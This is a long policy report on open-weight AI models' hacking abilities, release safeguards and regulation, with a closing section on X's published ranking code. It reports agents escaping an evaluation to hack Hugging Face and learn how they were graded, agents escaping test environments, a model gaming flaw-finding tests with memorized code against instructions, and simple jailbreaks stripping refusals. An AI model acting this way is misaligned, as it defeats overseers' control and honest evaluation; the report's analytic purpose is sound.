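GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, so they had been catching up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found the model's hacking ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6.

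The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. At these prices, volunteers who maintain free software could check it far more often, and criminals could try far more targets.

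AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, so they may be somewhat more capable than they appeared. It treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task. Its cost estimates use advertised prices, which may differ from the actual cost of the computing.

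### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

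One success in ten may sound reassuring, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures, as was the case on the simulated network, which had no active defenders or defensive software. The model was also not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. With only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate of either 1% or 40%. AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

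K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most serious outcome is being able to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. K3 achieved it for none, even though its safeguards did not block its attempts.

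### Z.ai's delayed release

On 14 August, three weeks after that assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted more time to test and strengthen the safety controls. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model for this work through practice in controlled environments. During the delay, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3.

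*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of model weights.

The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen give the scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use:

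| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| The same, in six hours | 130 | 247 |

With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more. AISI similarly found the open-weight model close behind on short tasks and further behind on long ones. For now, this probably favours defenders a little, since an attacker has to keep working after finding a flaw, while someone who only wants to repair it can often stop there.

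Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. The partners therefore benefited most from the two-week delay, because they could use the model to look for flaws before everyone else had it, although two weeks is very little time to fix any they found.

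### Anthropic's findings and the government's

CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so its conclusions need checking against those of assessors who don't.

The two largely agree on the model's ability. In *GLM-5.3*, a post on a hosting company's blog, Blanco (2026) reports that CAISI called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the best US models. Blanco also reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance.

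"Level with Mythos" and "four months behind" describe nearly the same finding, though the first sounds more alarming. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. By then Anthropic had the stronger Mythos 5, which was well ahead of GLM-5.3 at writing exploits by Z.ai's own figures. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large jump in GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Attack-code ability of the Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 more than double its predecessor's"). Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't seem to have distorted this part of its assessment.

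Estimates of the gap vary with the tests used. Epoch AI's longer estimate of six to seven months is also for GLM-5.3, but it comes from an index that combines several tests, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Together, these measurements suggest a lag of roughly four to seven months.

Anthropic's conclusions about safeguards are harder to accept as stated. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never got past Claude's. They conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. However, Blanco notes that the simulation did not run any code, so it tested whether the model would help with an attack, not whether the attack would have worked.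 Anthropic also chose which techniques to try on its own product.

An outside test supports the finding that GLM-5.3 rarely refuses. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model refused none. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But stronger refusals would have gained Z.ai only a little time. According to Anthropic, several developers published versions within days that had the refusals removed.

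Irregular also found that models can score well at finding flaws by relying on memorized code. The company had planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, much of which language models have seen in training. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, GLM-5.3 had drawn on memorized code, which can reveal where the original was changed. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when instructed not to. Closed models also rely on memorized code, so the problem casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between open and closed models. It would matter most to a company that wants to check private code no model has seen.

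But GLM-5.3 can also find new flaws. Blanco describes a trial in which Anthropic had an expert work with the model for a day, which took less than an hour of the expert's attention. The model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack on people who visit a web page. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

### The case for defenders

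The signatories of the July 2026 letter hosted by Microsoft want defenders to have models as capable as the ones attackers use. They expect many teams with such models to find and repair more flaws than a few companies could. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The signatories include companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which specialise in cyber defence but would also save money if models were cheap.

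Joshua Saxe makes a more detailed case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He was the technical lead for AI security at Meta and has since co-founded a security company, according to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*. Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, control the software under attack and can test it with AI before they release it. He thinks skilled attackers gain less from AI than defenders because they could already get into almost any organisation, while defenders have been losing and have every reason to adopt AI quickly. He adds that AI has been good at tricking people for several years, yet attackers have not completely changed how they work.

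Defenders can already check code with open-weight models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

However, the largest defensive effort of this kind so far used a closed model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before any similar model was public, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders can therefore benefit from a powerful model whose weights are unpublished, provided the developer gives them access.

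Many defenders will never be on such a list. A small software project may not be important enough to qualify, a bank may be unwilling to send its code to another company's servers, and a foreign hospital could lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Open weights solve these problems. But an approved defender can already use the best closed models, so open weights offer little more than lower prices and privacy. An attacker gains a model that nobody monitors and no company can withdraw. Saxe himself thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. If he is right, publishing the weights removes an obstacle that mainly affected attackers.

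In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns about criminals and state-linked groups running teams of hacking agents on their own computers, where no AI company can see them. He still wants American labs to release more open-weight models. These positions are compatible because the Chinese models are already available, so withholding an American model of the same strength would take nothing away from attackers. This marginal-risk argument doesn't justify releasing a model much better at hacking than those already available.

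### Who can repair flaws faster?

Closed developers give defenders a head start when they limit access to a new model. Glasswing's members had a head start of four to five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. AISI likewise regards the gap between closed and open-weight models more generally as a short window to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

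To close a security flaw, someone has to find it and write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install that fix. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that AI has made the first part easy enough and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes". Publishing a fix can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. In one Anthropic test that Blanco cites, an exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40 to make with GLM-5.3. At that price, an attacker can afford to target organisations that used to be too small to be worth the trouble.

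Finding more flaws does little to protect devices that are rarely updated. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but SecureWorld's *Alert*, an article on GLM-5.2, carries a warning that the greatest exposure is in industrial equipment, security cameras, door controls and building systems, whose owners seldom update them and often don't know exactly what they have.

A Lawfare commentary argues that governments should focus on better security instead of trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors, which it calls "an unwinnable battle". The commentary is right that a few months' delay can't protect a system for ever, but delay makes repair more effective, because every extra month lets more people install fixes before attackers catch up. A strong open-weight model therefore probably helps defenders more where updates are quick and attackers more where they are slow. Hospitals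 and factories tend to update slowly, so the early losses could be serious even if software as a whole ends up safer.

### Attacks on record in 2026

The most prominent breaches by AI in 2026 came from closed models that nobody had told to attack outsiders. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI's agents also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malware to it. *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026) attributes that summer's cyberattacks to frontier models still in development.

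The incidents are poor evidence that publishing weights is safer, although advocates of release can fairly say that keeping weights private did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop its agents and investigate what they had done, but nobody has that power over agents running on a stranger's computer. Open-weight models can also break out of tests. In its account of agents escaping from test environments, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* links to a case involving Kimi K3.

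People have also used closed models for deliberate attacks. Saxe points to two Anthropic reports, one on criminal "vibe hacking" and one on what the company called the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Anthropic could write these reports because the attackers were using its service.

There is much less public evidence on open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had security researchers worried that advanced hacking would become much cheaper and more accessible, but this was a warning, not a record of attacks. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that anything had changed. Lambert thought that if Anthropic had released Mythos by accident, there would have been more incidents but no sudden jump, and the world would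 probably have been more or less fine. He said public information linked most known AI attacks to closed models.

That record is bound to be lopsided, because only developers of closed models can see how people use them. A month is also a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it to a particular model. Lambert admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the answer would take years to become clear.

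Lambert was less sure by the end of the month. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, and in GitLab, where programmers store code. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency responders were strained, which Lambert read as a sign that the system was working. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, often a defender before any attacker, so the number of disclosures doesn't measure the number of attacks. It also doesn't show whether the finders used open or closed models. To settle the question, investigators would need to record which model attackers used and how long a fix had been available, and compare the damage with what attackers were already doing with closed models and older tools.

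## Under what conditions should powerful weights be released?

Most people in this debate want developers to publish some models, but not all. Most of their proposals try to compensate for the fact that a developer can't reverse a release. Some would build protection into the weights, while others would slow the release or make it depend on tests. Governments could make either approach compulsory.

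### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse does not remove the underlying knowledge, so people can easily restore access to it. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge at all. The developer searches the training text for material on, say, dangerous pathogens and deletes it before training begins.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. It filtered the training data in two stages because hundreds of millions of documents were too many to examine closely. A simple program first searched each document for words from a list of technical terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two, which cleared about 92% of the main training text. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the rest and reject documents too closely related to bioweapons.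 Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested them with public questions on biology that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss of performance in unrelated subjects.

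The filtered models' protection also held through 10,000 further training steps (small adjustments of the weights) on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The best methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, so a harmless user would be less likely to weaken this safeguard by accident.

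But the barrier is lower than these numbers make it seem. 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount" and think collecting good expert material would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than paying for the computing. Filtered models could also still use information given to them, such as through a search tool. This is a serious gap, given how much web access helped OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss.

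The models in the study were also small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained as chatbots. Filtering may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies, covering models of up to 5 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as models grew. Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

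Filtering training data has also failed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in gpt-oss. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on niche topics or on tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on specialized knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering promising for open-weight models but warns that it can be expensive, make mistakes and damage the rest of the training data.

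Filtering training data seems most promising against biological attacks and least promising against hacking. A developer can remove most virology papers from the data and still have a good general assistant, but a model that writes software well has already learned much of what it needs for hacking. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

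### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. Tamper-resistant training aims to prevent later fine-tuning from restoring an unwanted ability. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to restore the ability and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. A related approach, "unlearning", tries to erase knowledge of a subject from the finished model.

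These methods have performed poorly so far. Their developers often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers tested the methods, the best held out for only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes difficult enough to deter people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models among the problems that still need research.

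These methods may be more useful as a second layer. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The combination held up better than either method alone, and circuit-breaking made models worse at using dangerous information given in a prompt. But none of the combinations withstood every attack tested.

### Modules that a developer can remove

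When a company filters its training data to keep certain abilities out of a model, its own products lose those abilities too. To offer a full model to approved laboratories and a safer one to the public, it has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a cheaper alternative.

Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training program reaches a text on virology, it switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore gathers mostly in its own module. The output of such a layer is

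h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the main part, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the main part always stays on. Before publishing the weights, a developer could delete the virology module and keep the rest.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering would have, with little effect on other subjects, and the loss was much harder to reverse than with unlearning. GRAM removed more of the model's ability than filtering did when half the training texts had no subject label. In that test, the GRAM model did as well on the subjects it was supposed to lack as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training,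 while the filtered model matched one that had completed 85%.

The 60% figure can overstate how much knowledge remains, because the researchers measured how well the model predicts text, and a model that knows only grammar and general science can predict a fair amount of a virology paper. They found that the gap between full and restricted models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than their largest model, so the method may work differently at that scale. They also don't know how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they accept that closely entangled abilities may be impossible to separate.

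Roland and colleagues advertise a fivefold saving because they compared one GRAM run with five separately filtered models. A company that needs only a public version and a restricted one would save about half, which could still be a large sum when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. GRAM might also lead some closed developers to publish weights, since they could keep selling the full model.

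None of this helps with models that are already public, because developers have to filter or divide the knowledge while they train.

### Tests and staged access

A useful safety test for an open-weight model has to measure what the model can do after retraining, because people will retrain it. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, and when Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. A developer that runs this kind of test may discover a danger in time to act on it. But testers can't try every possible modification, so the result is only a lower limit on what the model could do. Thorough tests also cost money, which is a bigger burden for a start-up than for Google.

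A developer can learn more about a model by offering it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update had made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

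Staged access makes users wait and uses the developer's computing power. A developer that runs short of capacity, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, has a strong reason to publish the weights quickly. K3 was available only as a hosted service for ten days, which was too short to learn much about misuse.

Some researchers hope for a compromise in which users run most of the model themselves and the developer keeps a few layers on its servers. This slows the model down, and outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to publish encrypted weights that work only with the developer's cooperation, but existing tools handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, at least tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. The developer could still switch the model off under either arrangement, so neither replaces a full release.

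### Delay and access for vetted users

A developer could wait to publish a model until closed models of similar ability had been in use for some time. Meanwhile, defenders could use the closed models to fix their software, and everyone could see how criminals used them. Open-weight models already trail closed ones in hacking ability by an estimated four to seven months, so requiring a four-month wait would change little for most of them today. It would mainly affect developers that caught up faster or that led the field and wanted to publish at once.

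*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, doubts that holding a model back achieves much. It says that within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running older open-weight models on the software Mythos had examined. This is good evidence that several weaker models can together find flaws that one strong model finds. But flaws are easier to find in a program already known to have serious ones, and finding a flaw isn't the same as exploiting it. Even the newer Kimi K3 did badly at exploiting flaws. So delaying release probably gives defenders some time, though less than the gap between two models' release dates would suggest.

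Delaying release by months would help little against a pandemic virus, since vaccines and other defences take years. For that danger, it makes more sense to restrict the relevant capability to people who need it.

Vetted access can mean a hosted service for approved users, as in Project Glasswing, or a copy of the weights for approved laboratories. Hosted access is easier to control because users who have a copy of the weights can leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. But some research requires the weights themselves. Under either arrangement, whoever chooses the approved users has the kind of power that release is supposed to disperse, and some people, such as Gladstein's dissident, would not want to identify themselves to a company.

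These drawbacks are easier to justify for a few dangerous abilities than for a whole general-purpose model. A reasonable policy would let developers freely publish models that stay well below a fixed danger level even after retraining. Models that are strong mainly at hacking could be released after a delay in which defenders, including small projects and foreign hospitals, have real access to them. Developers should not publish a model that could substantially help someone make a pandemic virus unless they have removed that ability and outsiders have tried and failed to restore it. On current evidence, nobody can promise that outsiders would fail to restore it in a frontier model.

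### Who has to prove what?

American policy used to favour release unless there was evidence of serious added harm. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with agreed thresholds and acting if the risks grew. President Biden had requested the advice in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

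Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that would reverse the burden of proof for advanced models. Developers would open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. They point out that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Both approaches depend on knowledge that is often missing. Under NTIA's, a dangerous model could be released before anyone had gathered evidence of the danger. Under Özcan and colleagues', a useful model could stay private because nobody can prove that it won't cause harm. Nobody can recall published weights, so releasing a model by mistake is harder to correct than withholding one by mistake. This favours the stricter approach as the possible damage grows. NTIA's approach is still the sensible one for models that could do little damage, such as one that mainly writes better emails.

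### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, though their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To qualify, a model must have a free and open licence as well as published weights, so Kimi K3's commercial restrictions would probably rule it out.

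A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

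| Law | Main duties for the largest developers or riskiest models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine a year later |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
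| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The state laws mostly require companies to explain and report what they do, and don't require a licence to publish weights. Incident reporting is also less useful for open-weight models, because the developer may never hear about an incident and can't withdraw the model if it does.

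Thresholds based on computing power suit open-weight models especially poorly. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the number of operations in the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the number in the Californian one, while Grok 4, which had about the same score, was well above both. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but a purely numerical rule would not cover the most efficient developers.

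### Mandatory testing for every capable model

Amodei's proposal would avoid this problem by looking at what a model can do. In his July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He mentioned the research on modules as one way an open-weight model might pass. As of December, the proposal had not become a federal requirement.

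Commentators who oppose a ban can support such tests. An article on Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but also says the industry's campaign for open weights "overshot its mark". It says there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks, since closed models pose such risks too.

The same test would be harder for open-weight developers to pass, because they would have to show that the model is safe without the filters, monitoring and account bans that a closed developer can point to. Anthropic would gain commercially from this. But the difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, so Anthropic's gain is more a reason to have independent testers and published criteria than a reason to have no tests.

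Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. He thinks China might cooperate on testing for biological weapons risks, because it would be in as much danger as anyone else.

### The threat of an American ban

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* says the government had also weighed sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it seemed certain that the government would put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

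By mid-October, Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a narrower approach of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases, and support for American competitors. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a September bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

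The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the most detailed case for stronger action in a joint report on 20 November. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. The chairmen compare these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin.

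The difficulty of tracing copies is a good argument for keeping records of which models a company uses, and "Know What Is Running" is one of the report's main recommendations. It is a weaker argument for a ban, since it would also make a ban hard to enforce. The other main recommendations are to build American alternatives, share information on threats, punish illicit distillation, and agree on lasting rules with allies.

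### What could a ban reach?

A government can order a developer within its territory not to publish a model. If a model has already been published, it can forbid its own agencies to use it, make download sites remove it, and fine companies that offer it as a service. These measures would stop most ordinary use, especially of the largest models, since most of their users depend on a hosting company that a government can find.

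A ban would have much less effect on the people it was meant to stop. Someone planning a serious crime can keep an old copy or get one abroad, and has no reason to obey a rule written for businesses. Amodei makes this point against banning Chinese models, and the House report contains an example, though it isn't presented as one. The report cites public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning American firms from using DeepSeek would not have affected that attack.

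Export controls have a similar weakness. The June directive worked because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on computers it controlled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is training chips, because China makes too few of its own, and Amodei wants tighter controls on them. Chip controls could slow the next generation of Chinese models but would not affect existing weights.

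If the United States instead applied export controls to its own open weights, developers would have to check every customer. According to a commentary on Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the country. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and draws attention to the companies that provide access to models. Companies that host an open-weight model could screen requests to it much as Anthropic screens requests to its own models. This would bring back gatekeepers, but there would be many of them, and a customer with enough hardware could still run the model without one.

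Foreign developers would comply with an American rule only if they had something to lose. Z.ai, which the House report calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, and it released GLM-5.3 anyway. The list limits what Americans can sell to Z.ai but doesn't stop the company from releasing weights. A Chinese developer that hopes to sell its services in America might agree to tests, but a rule that shuts it out of the market would remove that incentive.

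### China's undecided position

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights much more easily than the US government could. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and openness. Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster notes that Xi also called for security and "controllability". Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals with openness.

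Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown. The state already checks the identity of internet users and watches the platforms where they could reach a large audience, and the strongest models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. This is a discouraging answer to Gladstein, because it suggests that the Chinese government doesn't see open weights as much of a threat to its control of communication. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change its policy.

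Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were already warning in early July that such a change could be close. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Even so, Moonshot was able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### Countries that depend on other people's weights

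Another commentary on Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, it would probably not slow China but would push governments and universities that can't train a leading model towards Chinese ones. R Street makes the same point about the June shutdown. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began, and the shutdown gave developers in cities such as Jakarta and Nairobi another reason not to rely on an American service.

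This is a strong argument against a ban that applies only to American developers. It is weaker against a shared testing rule, which could leave plenty of tested models available. It does not justify publishing a model that could help cause a pandemic, since the users in Nairobi would be in danger too.

If the US and Chinese governments both restricted new releases, other countries could keep using the copies they had, so the te reo Māori speech models and the cassava app would still work. But models without successors would slowly fall behind, including in the cyber defence that hospitals and banks need. A country that didn't want to depend on either government would have to store the weights, own enough computers to run them, and pay people to keep improving them. It could perhaps do this with its neighbours, since the Swiss consortium's public model suggests that such cooperation is possible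 on a smaller scale.

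## What did Twitter and X publish, and what can outsiders learn from it?

X's ranking code is of little use without X's posts and users, so its public value depends on what people can learn by reading it or building on it. Since 2023, Twitter and X have published ranking code in two GitHub repositories (public folders on a site where programmers share code). Every release left out something important, though the latest left out much less.

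### The releases from 2023 to 2026

| Release | What was new | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | Much of the recommendation code, with the score weights in a separate file | Trained models and user data |
| July 2023 | Revised code, including a boost for creators eligible to sell subscriptions | Trained models and user data |
| September 2025 | A rebuilt "For you" feed, with code for using labels from the language model Grok | Trained models, user data, current score weights and Grok's instructions |
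| 20 January 2026 | A second repository with a rewritten system | Score weights, trained model, training data and advertising code |
| 15 May 2026 | A miniature ranking model that outsiders can run, and code for placing advertisements | Score weights, full-size model and training data |
| 13 August 2026 | Score weights and the rules for filtering posts | Training data and at least one ranking switch |

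Musk has twice promised to keep the public code up to date. On the day of the first release, he said Twitter would change its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours and add substantial improvements to the repository. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, count only two substantive updates to that repository since then, in July 2023 and September 2025.

He made a more specific promise on 10 January 2026, which PPC Land quotes. He would publish the new algorithm within seven days, including the code that recommends advertisements, and repeat this every four weeks with comprehensive notes for developers. X took ten days and left out the advertising code. It published its next major update on 15 May, nearly four months later. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an analysis written with several AI models, reports one commit (a saved set of changes) to the repository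 in January and two on 15 May, so X apparently published nothing in between. On a four-week schedule, seven updates were due by mid-August, but the only major ones on record are those of May and August.

X seems to have broken its promise for about seven months and roughly kept it since. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick lists changes to one score weight in late September, mid-October, early November and December, and other code changes during November. Mick is a marketer who reads the releases with an AI model's help, so this is weaker evidence than an official log.

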